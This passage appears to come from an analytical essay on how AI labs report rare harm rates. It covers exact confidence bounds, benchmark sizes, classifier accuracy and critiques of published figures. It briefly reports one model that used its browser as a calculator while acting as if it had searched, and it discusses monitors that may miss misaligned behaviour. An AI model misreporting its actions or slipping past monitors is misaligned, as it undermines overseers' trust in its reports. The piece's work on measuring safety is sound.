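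> From 1 to 7 June 2026 our assistant held 1,000,000 conversations, not counting those that users deleted. A conversation is a failure if any response in it meets our published definition of harmful, which we fixed on 20 May. Our classifier ran on every conversation and flagged 2,000. Without seeing the flags, reviewers read 200 flagged and 400 unflagged conversations drawn at random from the full lists. They found 60 failures in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged one. We estimate a failure rate of 0.06%. With 95% confidence, the rate was at most 0.85%. This one-sided limit adds exact (Clopper–Pearson) bounds for the two groups. We fixed the sample sizes before the audit and assigned 0.5 percentage points of the 5% permitted error to the flagged group and 4.5 to the unflagged group. The limit assumes that reviewers recognised every failure, which we did not test, and it covers that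 week only.

A reader can recompute the two exact bounds, 780 flagged and 7,707 unflagged conversations, which total 8,487 in a million, or about 0.85%. If the operator had not disclosed how it divided the permitted error between them, a reader might have assumed an even split and calculated 0.99%. Without the pool sizes, a reader would have only the raw audit rate of 10%.

Few people will read a paragraph that long, so the operator also needs a short version. "At most 0.85%, from 600 human checks" is better than "about 0.06%", because the estimate alone doesn't show that the audit results are also consistent with a much higher rate.

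The same audit could also produce this:

> Our safety classifier is 99.9% accurate. Experts reviewed 600 conversations and found no harmful ones that the classifier had missed. Only 0.06% of our conversations are harmful.

All three sentences come from the audit data. The sample results imply that the flagger classifies 99.86% of conversations correctly, which rounds to 99.9%. But a flagger that never marked anything would classify 99.93% correctly, because only 750 in a million conversations are harmful. Of the 600 reviewed conversations, 200 were flagged and so could not have revealed a miss. The results from the other 400 are compatible with as many as 7,450 missed failures.

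The 0.06% figure assumes that no failures were missed. The 400 checks found none, but they might also have found none if ten times as many had been missed, so the operator could have published much the same paragraph about a system with nearly three times the failure rate.

### What a clean benchmark establishes

Many published safety results come from fixed sets of test prompts instead of real use. Kaur audited eight of these sets by calculating how often a model with a given harm rate would complete one without producing a harmful output. The table applies that calculation to five of them and adds the exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate for a run with no harmful outputs.

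| Suite | Prompts | Clean at a 1% rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% | Bound from a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 0.14% |

Kaur calls these percentages false-certification probabilities, but the name fits only if the developer claims a rate below the one at the top of the column. For example, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% passes AdvBench more often than not, and a developer who then claims that its rate is below 0.57% is correct.

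Kaur concludes that benchmarks work for common harms but not for rare ones. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough at 0.1%. All eight are too small to detect an improvement reliably. If a new model halves a harm rate of 1%, the chance of detecting the change ranges from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench.

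A clean run is weaker evidence for the lower of two harm rates when both rates are small. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same clean run multiplies those odds by only 1.3, while a run with exactly one harmful output multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.5. The two results are equally informative when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower is half that, and at smaller rates one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run.

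Kaur correctly adds that at 1% the clean run is the stronger evidence of the two. This is easy to misread, because at that rate a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the safer hypothesis. A model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times on average.

All these figures assume independent trials, and prompts written from shared templates make a run with no harmful answers more likely at every harm rate. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so a perfect score on either is weak evidence about harmful answers. Kaur acknowledges this and includes them because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim.

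A larger benchmark might not measure the failure rate in real use. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. Without an assumption linking benchmark prompts to real queries, a benchmark run with no failures puts no upper bound on the rate of harm in ordinary traffic. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks, and that resemblance may be what matters for the worst harms.

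Expert attacks need to be counted differently. If a tester sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole attack as one trial. One failed attack can still be strong evidence that the model is safe. If the procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack multiplies the odds of safety by nine. If it also breaks 85% of safe models, the factor is only 1.5. A laboratory that reports a failed attack should therefore say how often the same procedure works on a model known to be unsafe.

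### Rates that laboratories have published

A few laboratories have published rates from real use. The table compares three of them with the reporting list.

| Source and traffic | What the laboratory measured | Human checks of that traffic | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, March 2026 | AI grader found unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of 100,000 assistant turns | None reported | One standard error, in charts |
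| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | AI classifier rated 0.076% of conversations severe for reality distortion potential | None | 95%, for sampling error only |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | None reported | None |

None of these disclosures supports an upper bound on the failure rate without an assumption about the classifier's sensitivity.

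Williams and colleagues disclose the most. They give the dates, a short definition of each category and the types of traffic they excluded, such as business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. Their labels come from GPT-5 Thinking, prompted to act as a grader. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier safety documents, but the paper gives no error rates for them.

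If the self-harm rate comes from all of the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations in the study, it represents about 26 flagged turns. The exact 95% interval for how often the grader flags a turn would then be 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, counting only sampling error. If the grader wrongly flagged one turn in 27,000, that would account for all 26 flags. People could check whether the flags are false by reading those turns.

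Missed failures are much harder to rule out. To show that they are no more common than the published rate, people would have to read about 81,000 random unflagged turns and find no failures. The alternative is to assume a minimum share of failures that the grader catches. If it catches at least half, the upper limit is about 11 per 100,000. If it might catch only 5%, the limit is about 110.

Williams and colleagues also claim that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT turns, a bound that readers can recompute. They assumed that their automated audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and divided the permitted 5% error equally among them, which gave each 0.5%. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 turns, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples.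 The bound follows because the audit found no new kinds.

The bound's main weakness is that it assumes the audit has perfect recall. The only evidence for this is that the method would have caught one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. If the audit recognises only a tenth of the occurrences of some new behaviour, the limit for that behaviour rises tenfold to 0.029%. This is still the best-documented of the laboratory claims here, because the assumption is explicit and readers can substitute their own estimate of recall.

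Reports should label forecasts made before release separately from measured rates. For the same calculator behaviour, the team's simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real traffic was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product. An interval for sampling error does not account for those differences.

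Detection limits can also mislead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no cases 37% of the time, so finding none would not show that the behaviour is rarer. In a related post about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, OpenAI gives a more useful limit, the true rate at which there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which is about 0.003%.

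Sharma and colleagues' rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, with a sampling interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. If their screening model dropped about 12% of relevant conversations, as it did in a separate test, the rate would be 0.086%, which is above that interval. The 50 human-labelled conversations were in English, came from user-submitted feedback and included additional severe cases, so they can't replace a random audit of ordinary traffic.

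For privacy reasons, nobody read the 1.5 million conversations themselves. This is reasonable, but it rules out the audit that a bound requires. One compromise is to randomly sample conversations from users who agree to human review and limit the claim to those users. Anthropic's public summary says that reality distortion potential "occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations". "Our classifier rated roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations as severe" would be more accurate.

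OpenAI's October 2025 figure describes users' distress, not failures by the model. OpenAI reports failures only as a relative change. Responses to users at risk of self-harm or suicide fell short of its guidelines 65% less often than before, which could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%. Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Those reviews are useful for comparing models on hard cases but not for estimating a failure rate in ordinary use.

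A more recent comparison has a similar gap. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Flags can change much less than failures, as in the shared example. Failures may not have fallen at all if the monitor catches only half as large a share of Astra's failures as of Sol's.

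### Common phrases and what they support

| Phrase | What it supports |
|---|---|
| "No failures found" | A rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, if people checked n random outputs and recognise every failure. Without n, no limit at all. |
| "Our experts could not break it" | Strong evidence only if the same attack usually works on unsafe models and rarely on safe ones. |
| "99% accurate classifier" | No limit on the failure rate. When failures are rare, a classifier that flags nothing is more than 99% accurate. |
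| "Rate below 0.01%" | A limit on failures if about 30,000 random human checks found none. With far fewer checks, the claim depends on a prior or on trust in the classifier. |
| "Half as many flags" | A change in flags. The change in failures could be larger, smaller or zero. |
| "65% fewer harmful responses" | A relative improvement, if the measurement is sound. It gives no rate without the starting point. |
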